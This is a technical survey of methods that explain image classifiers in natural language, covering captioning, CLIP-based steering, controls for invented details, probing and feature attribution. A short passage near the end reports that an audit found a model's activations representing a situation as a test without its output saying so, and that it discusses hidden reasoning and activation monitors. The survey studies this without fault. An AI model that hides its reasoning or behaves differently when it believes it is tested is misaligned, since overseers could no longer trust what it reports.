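|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Class only | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Picture, class and reward | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The third column shows how closely the generated sentences resemble what people wrote about the correct species, compared with what they wrote about other species. For the last column, two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences of five models for 91 pictures, so the average rank is 3. The full model did best on every measure, but the bird watchers only slightly preferred it to the model that never received the picture.

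The class label can also override the picture. When the researchers gave the model a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it mentioned colours that weren't in the photograph. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) addresses this with a second model that checks whether each attribute in the sentence appears in the picture. This removes false statements about the bird, but a true statement can still be unrelated to the decision. The training sentences are descriptions of birds, and their writers weren't asked to explain why a bird belonged to its species or why a network classified it that way.

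### Writing the answer and the reason together

Most models of this kind have two parts, one that answers and one that explains the answer. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, objected that this separates the explanation from the reasoning behind the answer. Their model combines a frozen CLIP image encoder with a small version of GPT-2 that writes the answer and explanation in one sequence. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a study of how such explanations affect users, gives the form of this sequence as "the answer is <answer> because <explanation>".

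The researchers first trained NLX-GPT's language model on image captions and then on explanations for several tasks. One dataset, VQA-X, has 33,000 questions about pictures, along with answers and reasons. NLX-GPT answered 83.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 80.5% for the best earlier model. People gave its reasons a score of 83.2, compared with 71.5 for the earlier model's. On a harder task, judging whether a picture supports a statement, NLX-GPT did slightly worse than that earlier model on both measures.

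Writing both parts in one sequence connects them less than it seems to. The probability of the whole text splits into

p(answer, reason | picture) = p(answer | picture) × p(reason | answer, picture)

NLX-GPT generates its answer before its explanation, so the explanation can't influence the answer. The same network computes both, but it may use different information for each. NLX-GPT can also explain another model's answer if a user inserts that answer into the text. Two classifiers that give the same answer for a picture then get the same explanation, even if one relied on the bird and the other on the water.

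Sammani and colleagues proposed two tests to detect whether a model has learned stock reasons. In one, a language model reads the question and the reason, then guesses the answer. From "it has a long neck and black spots", it should guess a giraffe. It guessed correctly for 77.8% of NLX-GPT's reasons on VQA-X and 86.4% of the human ones. On a set of pictures of activities, the figures were 48.1% and 65.1%. In the other test, the model explains its answers for several similar pictures, and the researchers measure how alike the explanations are. The score was 63.8 out of 100 for the five most similar activity pictures. This is hard to interpret because similar reasons may be correct for similar pictures, and there is no human score for comparison. Both tests can expose vague text, but neither changes the picture or the network to find out what the answer depended on.

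### The objection that annotators supply the reasons

In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) reject this approach, including their own earlier models, because the explanations "reflect what dataset annotators desire". They extend the objection to DeViL, which learns from captions. One supervised explainer they give as an example is *Uni-NLX* (2023), which combines seven tasks in one model. *Uni-NLX* also provided ImageNet-X, a dataset of explanations that describe ImageNet's classes by their distinctive physical features.

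The objection is convincing if the aim is to find errors. If a classifier recognises fish by the hands of the people holding them, an explainer trained on ImageNet-X will still mention fins, because its training data do. The objection is less serious if the aim is only to teach people to recognise a grebe, which is close to what Hendricks and colleagues intended.

### Steering a language model without training it

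The alternative needs no explanations to learn from. A frozen language model proposes words, and another model steers it towards sentences that match the picture. Tewel, Shalev and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroCap*, did this with GPT-2 and CLIP. Starting from "Image of a", their method repeats these steps for each new word:

1. GPT-2 computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and the method keeps the 512 most likely.
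2. It adds each candidate to the sentence so far, and CLIP compares the 512 resulting sentences with the picture.
3. The similarities become target probabilities, pₖ ∝ exp(cos(sentence k, picture) / 0.01).
4. Five gradient steps move GPT-2's probabilities towards the target. They change only the stored vectors through which GPT-2 takes account of the earlier words, not its weights. A second term in the loss keeps the probabilities close to the original ones, so that the text stays fluent.
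5. GPT-2 chooses the next token from the new probabilities.

Dividing by 0.01 makes the steering strong. If the cosine is 0.30 for "eagle" and 0.27 for "man", the target for "eagle" is about 20 times (e³) the target for "man".

ZeroCap's captions differ from those of trained captioners. One for a tray of food reads "A flight meal being served on the Boeing 707", although the tray gives little indication of the type of aircraft. On COCO, ZeroCap had a CIDEr score of 14.6, compared with 108 to 141 for three trained systems, but it had the highest CLIPScore, 0.87 compared with 0.77 or 0.78 for the others.

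Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, introduced this measure to grade captions without human examples:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(picture, caption), 0)

The cosines were mostly between 0 and 0.4 in practice, so the measure multiplies them by 2.5 to spread them over a range of about 0 to 1. The measure works well for plain descriptions. Its rank correlation with expert ratings was 0.51 on one dataset, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr, and it scored a true caption above one with a wrong noun 87% of the time. It did poorly on news captions, where it matched people's choices in 65% of cases, compared with 93% for METEOR. The right news caption often depends on facts that aren't visible in the picture, and a classifier's reason for a decision isn't visible there either.

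ZeroCap's high CLIPScore is expected because its steering maximises nearly the same quantity. Tewel and colleagues acknowledge that their method "is optimized for this".

### Turning class weights into words

ZeroCap's loop can also start from the difference between two pictures' vectors. When Tewel and colleagues subtracted CLIP's vector for a photograph of an aeroplane from its vector for a caricature of one, the loop produced "A caricature illustration". The method didn't always work. For pictures of a skateboard tournament and a skateboard, subtraction gave "The event" in one direction but "schematic fossil view" in the other.

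Moayeri and colleagues used ZeroCap to describe a classifier's weights in words. The weight vector w(c) of a class has the same length as the features, so they can use their alignment map to move it into CLIP's space, where ZeroCap turns it into a single word. Crowdworkers saw this word with a collage of pictures from the class and judged whether the word was relevant. They accepted 95.1% of the words for a ResNet-50, 94.5% for a Swin transformer and 92.2% for a transformer first trained without labels.

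This is good evidence that the weights keep their broad meaning when they are mapped into CLIP's space. But for the invented classifier's "waterbird" weights, (1, 2, 0), people would accept "duck", "bird" and "lake", and only "lake" would show a user that water has the largest weight. The test counts a word as a success even if it only names the class, which the user already knew.

### Learning the classifier's weights from class names

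Sammani and Deligiannis combine steering with a CLIP-free map from text into the classifier's feature space. Each class has a name and a weight vector, which can serve as a training pair for this map. TextUnlock, a later method, maps in the opposite direction.

For class i, a text encoder that has never processed images turns "an image of a tench" into a vector sᵢ, and a small MLP turns sᵢ into a predicted weight vector. The loss is

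L = Σᵢ [1 − cos(MLP(sᵢ), w(i))]

Training uses no images and takes about ten seconds, but an ImageNet classifier provides only 1,000 training pairs. To make better use of them, the researchers randomly set some entries of sᵢ to zero and let the MLP learn to rescale its own output.

They trained the map on 900 ImageNet classes, used it to predict weights for the other 100 from their names, and let the classifier choose among all 1,000. For a ResNet-50, accuracy on pictures of those 100 classes was 33.3%, compared with 13.0% for ICIS, the best earlier method. Without the two additions, accuracy was 5.9%.

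The new map beat ICIS on new classes but was less accurate on the 900 familiar classes, at 66.8% compared with 74.2%. Weighting familiar and new accuracy by the number of classes gives 63.4% overall, compared with 68.1% for ICIS. When the choice was limited to the 100 new classes, the two methods were almost equal, at 50.9% and 49.8%. The new map therefore seems to predict weights that compete better with the familiar classes but are otherwise only slightly better. Other classifiers gained less or got worse. A BEiT transformer rose from 5.7% to 10.8%, and one vision transformer fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

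These figures matter for the explanations because a map that often misplaces the name of a new class may also misplace a phrase such as "a red glow", which is less like a class name. When the researchers ranked short phrases by their similarity to a BEiT model's features, the top phrase for a tench, a fish, was "10 legs". They suggest that the fins look like legs when the model cuts the picture into patches, but an error in the map would also explain the result.

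### Building the explanation word by word

To write a sentence, Sammani and Deligiannis attach a prefix of five learned vectors to each attention block of a frozen GPT-2. The loop resembles ZeroCap's, but it changes the prefix, and it scores each of the 512 candidate sentences by

cos(MLP(s), f(x))

where s is the candidate's text vector and f(x) contains the classifier's features. After up to 20 tokens the sentence is complete, and the method starts a new one with the improved prefix. It writes 20 sentences this way and keeps the one with the highest CLIPScore. One explanation takes about 35 seconds.

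Their main example is a picture of a leatherback turtle that a classifier labelled "volcano". The heat maps were uninformative, but the generated explanation mentions fire, lava flows and "a bright red glow", and the researchers conclude that the classifier is sensitive to shifts in colour. A ResNet-50's explanation for a jellyfish also mentioned that it glows. They found that most of the jellyfish in the training pictures do glow, so it is plausible that the classifier uses the glow as a spurious cue.

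### Comparing it with supervised explainers

The researchers compared their method with four versions of NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX, all trained on ImageNet-X. Besides CLIPScore, they measured the cosine similarity between the classifier's features for the original image and its features for an image generated from the explanation.

| Classifier | CLIPScore, supervised | CLIPScore, new method | Feature cosine, supervised | Feature cosine, new method |
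|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.4–28.5 | 30.6 | 0.703–0.710 | 0.708 |
| ViT-B/16 | 28.4–28.5 | 30.9 | 0.440–0.450 | 0.425 |
| DINOv2-B | 28.4–28.5 | 30.2 | 0.354–0.362 | 0.314 |
| BEiT-L/16 | 28.4–28.5 | 30.0 | 0.427–0.440 | 0.372 |

The CLIPScores here appear to be cosines multiplied by 100 rather than by 2.5. The supervised explainers' scores are the same in every row, presumably because these explainers write the same text whichever classifier is under study. This supports the objection to them, since text that doesn't change with the classifier can't describe a particular one.

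The new method's lead in CLIPScore is much weaker evidence. The researchers wanted to select the final sentence with a measure that had played no part in the steering, so they used CLIPScore, but they then graded the sentence with it too. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores of a picture's 20 sentences have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, selection alone would produce a lead of about two points. The supervised explainers' sentences were not selected this way. Grading a random one of the 20 sentences would remove the advantage from selection.

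Hendricks and colleagues had avoided this mistake nine years earlier. Their text classifier recognised the species from 59% of the full model's sentences and 22% of the picture-only model's. They called this accuracy "an unfair metric" because some of the models had been trained to raise it, and they compared the models on other measures.

The feature cosine is the only measure in the table that uses the classifier. The new method scores no better on it than text written without access to that classifier, and it scores worse for the three transformers. Sammani and Deligiannis call the measure suboptimal because it ignores the vectors' lengths. It does, but their steering also relies on cosine similarity to the same features. A more serious weakness is that a sentence that just names the object would probably score well. The scores therefore can't show that the supervised explanations are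 more faithful, but they don't support the claim that the new ones are either.

### Whether the sentence gives the reason

Sammani and Deligiannis's method uses the classifier's own features and weights, so two classifiers can get different sentences for the same picture. However, the steering compares each sentence with all of the features, without taking the predicted class into account. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* criticizes the method for this, and the invented classifier shows the effect.

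Suppose the "landbird" weights are (1, 0, 1), so that the map has a chance to learn a direction for branches from that class. The duck on the pond has features (1, 1, 1), and the "waterbird" weights are (1, 2, 0). Suppose also that the map places two candidate sentences as follows:

| Sentence | Mapped vector | Cosine with the features | Cosine with the "waterbird" weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duck on a pond | (1, 1, 0) | 0.82 | 0.95 |
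| A duck on a pond under branches | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.77 |

The steering ranks the second sentence higher, so the explanation becomes "this is a waterbird because it shows a duck on a pond under branches". The branches add one point to the "landbird" logit and nothing to the "waterbird" logit. The same description would follow "this is a landbird because".

In one published failure, the explanation for a pill bottle mentioned "a teaspoon of garlic powder", which the researchers trace to jars in the background. They also call their output "faithful image captioning", which is a better name than an explanation of the decision, provided that the map is accurate.

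Selecting the sentence by CLIPScore weakens even this claim. CLIP scores each candidate against the whole picture, so the top-scoring sentence may mention the red boat, which the invented classifier doesn't detect. Yamauchi and colleagues object to such scores and propose measuring how a sentence's direction changes the logit. A later section describes their method.

The volcano example has another possible explanation. Because the classifier answered "volcano", the picture's features probably lie close to the weights for that class, and the map has learned to place text about volcanoes there. Sentences about lava and fire would then score highly for any picture with that answer, whatever its colour. To test whether colour caused the answer, one could recolour the turtle and see whether the classifier still answers "volcano". Another test would be to run the method on a grey picture that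 the classifier mistakes for a volcano. If the sentence still mentioned a red glow, the words would be coming from the class name.

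## Does the text describe the classifier or the language model?

The "red glow" in the volcano example may have come from the class name instead of the picture. The same doubt applies to every method that adds a second model to the classifier. Translators learn from captions, many alignment maps learn from CLIP, and steering loops use a language model that has learned what people usually write about volcanoes. A fluent description can therefore contain information that the classifier's features lack.

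*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* calls one form of this problem "LM runoff". A language model describing a picture of a beach may mention someone building a sandcastle, because texts about beaches often do. A reader would then think the encoder had detected the sandcastle. The paper describes the problem as very limited because its captions contained real information about the images in several large datasets. This is good evidence that some of the words come from the image, but it doesn't show which ones.

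### Why a description of a bird mentions trees

Suppose a classifier's features consist of a single number, which is 1 for pictures of birds and 0 for all others. Suppose also that 40% of the captions for bird pictures mention a tree. If a translator makes the language model mention a tree with probability q, its average loss on this choice is

loss(q) = −0.4 × log q − 0.6 × log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.4, so a perfectly trained translator makes the language model mention a tree in 40% of its sentences about any bird, including a gull on bare sand.

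Counting words over many sentences, which Taghanaki and colleagues offer as a remedy for hallucinations, doesn't solve this problem. For the gull, 1,000 sentences might give these counts:

| Word | Probability per sentence | Expected count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.95 | 950 | 7 |
| Tree | 0.4 | 400 | 15 |
| Umbrella | 0.005 | 5 | 2 |

Counting removes "umbrella", a random error, but keeps "tree", a systematic one. Sampling more sentences only measures the wrong value more precisely. Keeping only words that appear in more than half of the sentences would remove "tree" here, but not a similar error that appears in 60% of them. This threshold would also remove real features that people seldom mention.

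Pooling the sentences for a whole class makes the problem worse. Suppose 40 of 100 bird pictures show a tree, and people mention the tree in exactly those 40 cases. With the bird-only features, each picture produces 400 sentences with "tree", or 40,000 in total. With features that also detect trees, 40 pictures produce 1,000 such sentences each and the other 60 produce none. The total is again 40,000, so the word clouds for the two classifiers would show "tree" at the same size.

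In TExplain's word clouds for whole categories, "tree" and "branch" are prominent for birds, and "water" is larger than "fish" for fish. Captions of such pictures would contain these words whether or not the classifier detects trees or water. The pictures with hidden birds are better evidence that the classifier responds to branches, but that evidence comes from the classifier's predictions, not from the generated text.

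### How much real systems add

Venhoff and colleagues' system has the same layout as a translator-based explanation. In one test, POPE, it had to say whether a named object was in the picture. It said "yes" for 84.9% of the objects that were present, but only 68.1% of its "yes" answers were correct. It also said "yes" for about 40% of the absent objects, if half of the questions were about absent objects, which fits its overall accuracy of 72.6%.

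The same calculation gives 59% for the first version of LLaVA and 7% for LLaVA-1.5. All three systems use a CLIP encoder, so many of the false objects probably come from the components after the encoder or from training. A tendency to answer "yes" to any question would also raise these figures, but wouldn't affect free descriptions in the same way.

The language model also affects how much of the information in the features reaches the text. Lee and colleagues connected one frozen encoder to language models of different sizes and trained the translators in the same way. With identical image features, accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose from 31.9% with a 4-billion-parameter model to 45.3% with a 14-billion-parameter model, while accuracy without the images stayed about the same. Because the language model can omit properties that the features contain as well as add ones they lack, the text is weak evidence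 of which properties the features contain.

The method used to read words from a vector can also change the result. Lee and colleagues examined GLM-5.2's vectors for a picture of a dog on grass. The logit lens, which compares a layer's vectors with the word vectors of the output layer, labelled the patches showing the dog as "grass" in the early layers. A second method, which calculates how a small change in each vector would affect the final word scores, labelled the same patches "dog" from layer 12. Lee and colleagues attribute the logit lens's error to the language model's tendency to predict certain words.

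### Five controls

Researchers can test where the words come from by removing or replacing one part of the system at a time:

| Control | What the researchers change | What the control can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Blind run | The language model receives no image | The question and general knowledge are enough to produce the answer |
| Untrained encoder | An encoder with random weights supplies the features | Training the translator is enough, whatever the features contain |
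| Class name only | The language model receives the predicted class instead of the features | The text only repeats what people write about the class |
| Swapped features | The features come from another picture with the same predicted class | The text is the same for every picture of the class |
| Limited capacity | The map between the models is simpler | The map recognises objects itself or memorises captions |

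For the bird-only classifier, the blind run and the untrained encoder would not expose the problem. Without an image, the language model might mention a tree in 5% of its sentences. If that rose to 40% with the classifier's features, the features would seem to contain trees, when they contain only "bird". A simple map doesn't help either, since a single weight is enough to connect "bird" with "tree". The class-name and swapped-feature tests would reveal the error, because "tree" would appear just as often as it did with the original features.

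**Blind runs.** Lee and colleagues ran every test twice with the same model and questions, once with the images and once without. The results for GLM-5.2 were:

| Test | Guessing | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| BLINK, one image per question | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% |
| BLINK, several images per question | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |

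The model's highest score is the weakest evidence that it uses the images. On MMMU, which asks university-level questions, it kept 83% of its advantage over guessing when it was given no images. On the single-image questions of BLINK, a test of visual perception, its whole advantage depended on the images. A later version built on GLM-5.3 scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro with images and 41.9% without. Very strong noise in the images also lowered its accuracy by 21 points, about as much as removing them did.

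The benefit also varied by subject. In accounting, where the images contained figures that the questions didn't repeat, they raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%. In art, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.7%. The percentages are consistent with 30 questions per subject, so the fall in art may be a difference of only two questions.

In one BLINK task, on how much light different surfaces reflect, the images lowered accuracy by 14.1 points, so they clearly affected the answers. A small or negative difference in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the image. To find out whether it does, one has to count how many answers the image changes.

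**Untrained encoders.** *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* combined this control with a blind run. It tested GPT-J on questions about pictures, either without worked examples or with four of them:

| Source of the image vectors | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind run) | 20.6% | 37.0% |
| NFRN50 with random weights | 25.3% | 37.4% |
| NFRN50 trained on class labels | 27.6% | 39.2% |
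| CLIP | 33.3% | 40.3% |

Without examples, the trained classifier NFRN50 beat the blind run by 7.0 points, but the untrained one beat it by 4.7. So most of the apparent benefit of the classifier's features didn't depend on anything the classifier had learned, which a comparison with the blind run alone would not have shown. The translator's output may have helped GPT-J in the way a well-chosen prompt would, whatever the picture showed.

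The captions depended much more on what the classifier had learned, and their CIDEr-D score was only about 5 when the classifier was untrained. CLIPScore differed less sharply between the trained and untrained classifiers, at 68.9 and 49.5. Because an untrained encoder can score almost 50, a small lead in CLIPScore is even weaker evidence about a classifier.

In Hendricks and colleagues' tests on 200 bird species, the model given only the class scored slightly higher than the one given only the picture, so knowing the species was at least as useful as having the features. They also ran a test with a wrong species label, which is close to swapping the features, except that they changed the class and kept the features.

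Taghanaki and colleagues don't report either of these controls for TExplain, or tests with a blind run or an untrained encoder. *DeViL* compares only trained encoders in its main experiments. Producing captions from the wrong picture's features would take almost no extra work, since the translator and the language model already exist.

**Limited capacity.** A powerful map can learn a task by itself, even if the features contain little that is relevant. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this in language research, where small classifiers called probes predict properties such as a word's part of speech from a model's vectors. In a control task, every word type receives a random label, which the probe can learn only by memorising it. The measure is

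selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe does well on both tasks, its high accuracy on the real one is weak evidence about the vectors. One could test a translator in a similar way by shuffling the captions among the training pictures. If the training loss still fell below the level achievable from general word frequencies alone, the translator would be memorising pictures.

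TExplain's translator is linear, but that would not have prevented it from memorising the pictures in its last training stage. It receives 443,136 numbers per picture, and a linear function with that many inputs can generally fit any values for that many pictures. The last stage used COCO, which has only about 120,000 captioned pictures. This doesn't show that the translator memorised them. A linear map from the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 has far less capacity to memorise.

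TExplain's text may also be accurate but little more than an ordinary caption, because the table of features it is generated from could preserve nearly everything in the picture. The classifier receives pictures of 384 by 384 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 442,368 numbers, and the table is slightly larger than that.

### Evidence that the text follows the features

Some of the best evidence that the text describes the classifier comes from *DeViL*, whose heat maps marked the written word "pizza" for CLIP's encoders but not for the ImageNet ResNet-50. They also marked the word "pirate", written on a stone, for CLIP's encoders. Other researchers had already found that CLIP recognizes words in pictures, which a classifier has little need to do to predict ImageNet's labels.

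All the encoders were connected to the same language model, and their translators were trained on the same captions. The language model's general associations with the word "pizza" therefore can't explain the difference. The ResNet's translator probably didn't fail either, because it produced the description "pizza on a wooden table" from the same kind of ResNet for a picture of real pizza. The evidence comes from only a few selected pictures, but it is specific, and the result could easily have turned out differently.

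Caption errors can also reveal the encoder's influence. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, GPT-J seldom named the right animal from BEIT's features, but the animal it most often confused with each species shared an average of 62% of the annotated traits, such as claws or stripes. Guessing based only on how often people mention each animal would not favor similar ones. BEIT's features group animals mainly by visible properties and habitat, which fits these mistakes.

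Moayeri and colleagues' mapped features gave poor results on reading digits, which points the same way, since CLIP would have done better from the picture itself. TExplain's results on Waterbirds are harder to interpret. Its text differs between the training and test sets, so it isn't producing fixed text for the class "waterbird". But the features of a waterbird over land may resemble those of a landbird, and TExplain could produce "tree" because of that resemblance even if the encoder detected no tree. Running TExplain with only the predicted class name would help separate these explanations.

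### Verbalised activations in language models

Researchers who study language models face the same problem. A model's activations are the vectors it computes while processing text, and several methods use a second language model, the verbaliser, to describe them in words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether these descriptions contain anything the verbaliser couldn't have produced from the original input alone.

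Patchscopes inserts an activation into the verbaliser's computation without further training, while LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. Both were tested on questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3 as both the model under study and the verbaliser, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. Llama 3 also answered 64% correctly when it received only the original text and the question. With another model, Ministral, the text-only version did better than both methods.

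Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama 3 given this imperfect reconstruction again scored about 64% on average. LIT could therefore be answering these questions by recovering the input and using general knowledge. The test can't rule this out, though it doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

For a stricter test, they trained the target model on biographies of invented people, so that only the target knew the facts. In one version the facts fitted what the names suggest, in the second they were shuffled among the people, and in the third the facts themselves were made up. The results for country of origin were:

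| Facts | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested by the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT did well only when the name was a good clue to the answer. On the shuffled version, the verbaliser's answers agreed more often with the original facts than with the ones the target had learned.

Li and colleagues also ran a reversed version of the test, which is even more convincing. They trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on made-up facts, so a faithful verbaliser should have had nothing to report. Averaged over six kinds of facts, LIT was right 27% of the time and Patchscopes 37%. When the target was also trained on the facts, the averages were 24% and 35%. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were lucky guesses, but training the target on the facts made no clear difference to accuracy.

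The study was limited to models with 8 billion parameters and mainly tested question answering. A linear probe trained to find the made-up facts in the activations was right only about 25% of the time, so the activations may have contained little of what the target knew, which could partly explain why the verbalisers failed. Results could also be better for image classifiers, because their features often discard much of the picture, leaving the language model less to reconstruct.

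*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) adds a check to the training. One language model describes an activation, and a second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description unrelated to the activation would score badly. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods.

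But reconstruction doesn't remove every invented detail. If the first model wrote "a bird in a tree" for every bird, the second could learn to ignore the tree and still rebuild the activation perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. Their audit is good evidence that investigators can use the descriptions to find real problems, but each statement still needs a separate check.

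Such checks matter more as developers rely more on methods that inspect a model's internals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey argues that concern about hidden reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. If a verbaliser served as such a monitor, an invented detail in its text could raise a false alarm or hide a real problem.

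### An experiment that would settle the matter

Li and colleagues recommend testing verbalisers on knowledge that only the target has, or on inputs for which the two models would give different answers. The same idea works for image classifiers. The test needs a property that one classifier detects and another doesn't, and that captions don't connect with the class. Umbrellas next to birds would be suitable:

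1. Train two classifiers of the same design on the same classes. In the first training set, an umbrella stands next to every bird and appears nowhere else. The second contains no umbrellas.
2. Check with linear separators that the first classifier's features reveal umbrellas and the second's don't. If both do, choose another object.
3. Train a translator for each classifier, using the same captions, language model and settings.
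4. Generate text for the same new pictures of birds, half of them with umbrellas.
5. Repeat this with features from other pictures that have the same predicted class, and with the class name alone.

If the text depends on the features, "umbrella" should appear often only for the first classifier, and only for pictures with umbrellas. If it appears equally often for both classifiers, it doesn't reflect the difference between them. TExplain's experiment with cats and apples used part of this design but had no second encoder for comparison.

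For a classifier already in use, the swapped features alone give a simple measure for each word:

lift = share of sentences with the word − average share after swapping features within the class

For the bird-only classifier, the lift of "tree" is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for every picture. For the classifier that also detects trees, it is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 when there is a tree and 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 when there isn't. The measure misses properties that all pictures of a class share. If every bird has a beak and the features encode it, swapping the features changes nothing, so "beak" also has a lift of 0.

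The empty-image method of Ferrando and colleagues can help with those properties. If activating only the entry for "bird" produces "tree", the word can't have come from a tree in a picture. Either the language model added it or the entry itself mixes birds with trees. One can tell which by checking whether the entry responds more strongly to birds in trees than to birds on sand.

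## What the features contain and what the decision uses

A description that passes every control in the previous section can still mislead someone who wants to know why a classifier chose a class. For the duck on the pond, with features (1, 1, 1), a translator might mention the branches, which the features do contain. But the "waterbird" weights are (1, 2, 0), so removing the branches leaves the logit at 3.

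Captions and similarity scores report what the features contain. Derivatives, bottleneck weights and interventions bear on what the decision uses, but each can fail in its own way:

| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Caption of the features | Which words go with such features in the training captions | It can mention properties that the decision ignores |
| Similarity to a phrase | How close the mapped features lie to the phrase | It can rank such properties first |
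| Derivative | How the logit responds to a small step in one direction | The direction may not match its name |
| Contribution of a feature | How much of the logit comes from that feature, compared with a baseline | It depends on the baseline and can miss interactions |
| Bottleneck weights | What the bottleneck's final layer uses | The concept scores may not match their names, and the original classifier may work differently |
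| Intervention | Whether the prediction changes when the property does | The change may affect other properties too, or another cue may compensate |

### Readable information that a network doesn't use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, points out that a network's vectors can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors. They then removed the directions it relied on and trained another, repeating this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how well BERT could still predict words:

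| Property | Accuracy of reading the property | Word accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A linear classifier could read the start of a phrase well, compared with the 59% accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Yet BERT predicted words just as accurately without this information. Across six properties, there was almost no correlation between how readable a property was and how much removing it mattered. Six is a small sample, but the last row alone shows that readable information can be irrelevant to the output. In other cases, a network can use what a classifier reads from it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, describes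 a 2018 study that found this by changing the vectors and measuring the effect.

Removing a direction can remove more than the intended property. Suppose that branches always hang over water in the example pictures, so that a separator for branches weights both features equally and points along (0, 1, 1). Removing that direction turns (1, 1, 1) into (1, 0, 0), and the logit falls from 3 to 1. Branches would then seem to affect the decision, although the whole drop comes from removing the water feature. An intervention has to remove all of the intended property and leave everything else unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures these two requirements as completeness and selectivity.

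### Derivatives and contributions

A derivative like TCAV's can also suggest that a network uses a property when it doesn't. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and changing only a bar's colour didn't change its answer. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1, the highest possible. The researchers suspect that the correlation between colour and class misled the method, which would be another case of entanglement.

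The opposite error is possible too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises and then levels off:

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the derivative at x = 2 is 0. x would appear to have no influence on the output if we judged by that derivative.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The contribution of entry i is

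IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the contribution is 2 × ½ = 1. The contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

For a linear head, the formula reduces to the weight times the difference between the feature and its baseline. A baseline of zero gives the same contributions as the concept bottleneck, including 2 for water on the pond and 0 on dry sand. If the baseline is an average picture with features (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), water contributes 1 for the pond and −1 for the sand. The contribution of water therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

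Contributions are harder to interpret when features interact. Suppose a classifier needs both shape and water, so it computes its logit as min(shape, water). For a picture with shape 1 and water 3, integrated gradients assign the entire logit of 1 to shape and nothing to water, yet removing the water would lower the logit to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and note that another method splits the credit equally between the two inputs. They consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

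Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this weakness is general. For moderately complex models, any method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying spurious features. Running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can work better. Features don't interact in a linear head, so a feature's contribution with a zero baseline shows exactly how setting that feature to zero would change the logit. The theorem is a problem mainly for contributions of pixels or units in earlier layers.

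### TEXTER: selecting features before naming them

Contributions have no names, while similarity to phrases supplies names without regard to the decision. TEXTER, the method in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, combines the two. It explains a prediction as follows:

1. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero and 100 steps, give each unit's contribution to the logit of the predicted class. The method keeps the six units that contribute most.
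2. An optimiser synthesises a "concept image" that excites these units as strongly as possible.
3. The classifier computes features for six crops of the concept image, and a linear map like Text-To-Concept's carries them into CLIP's space.
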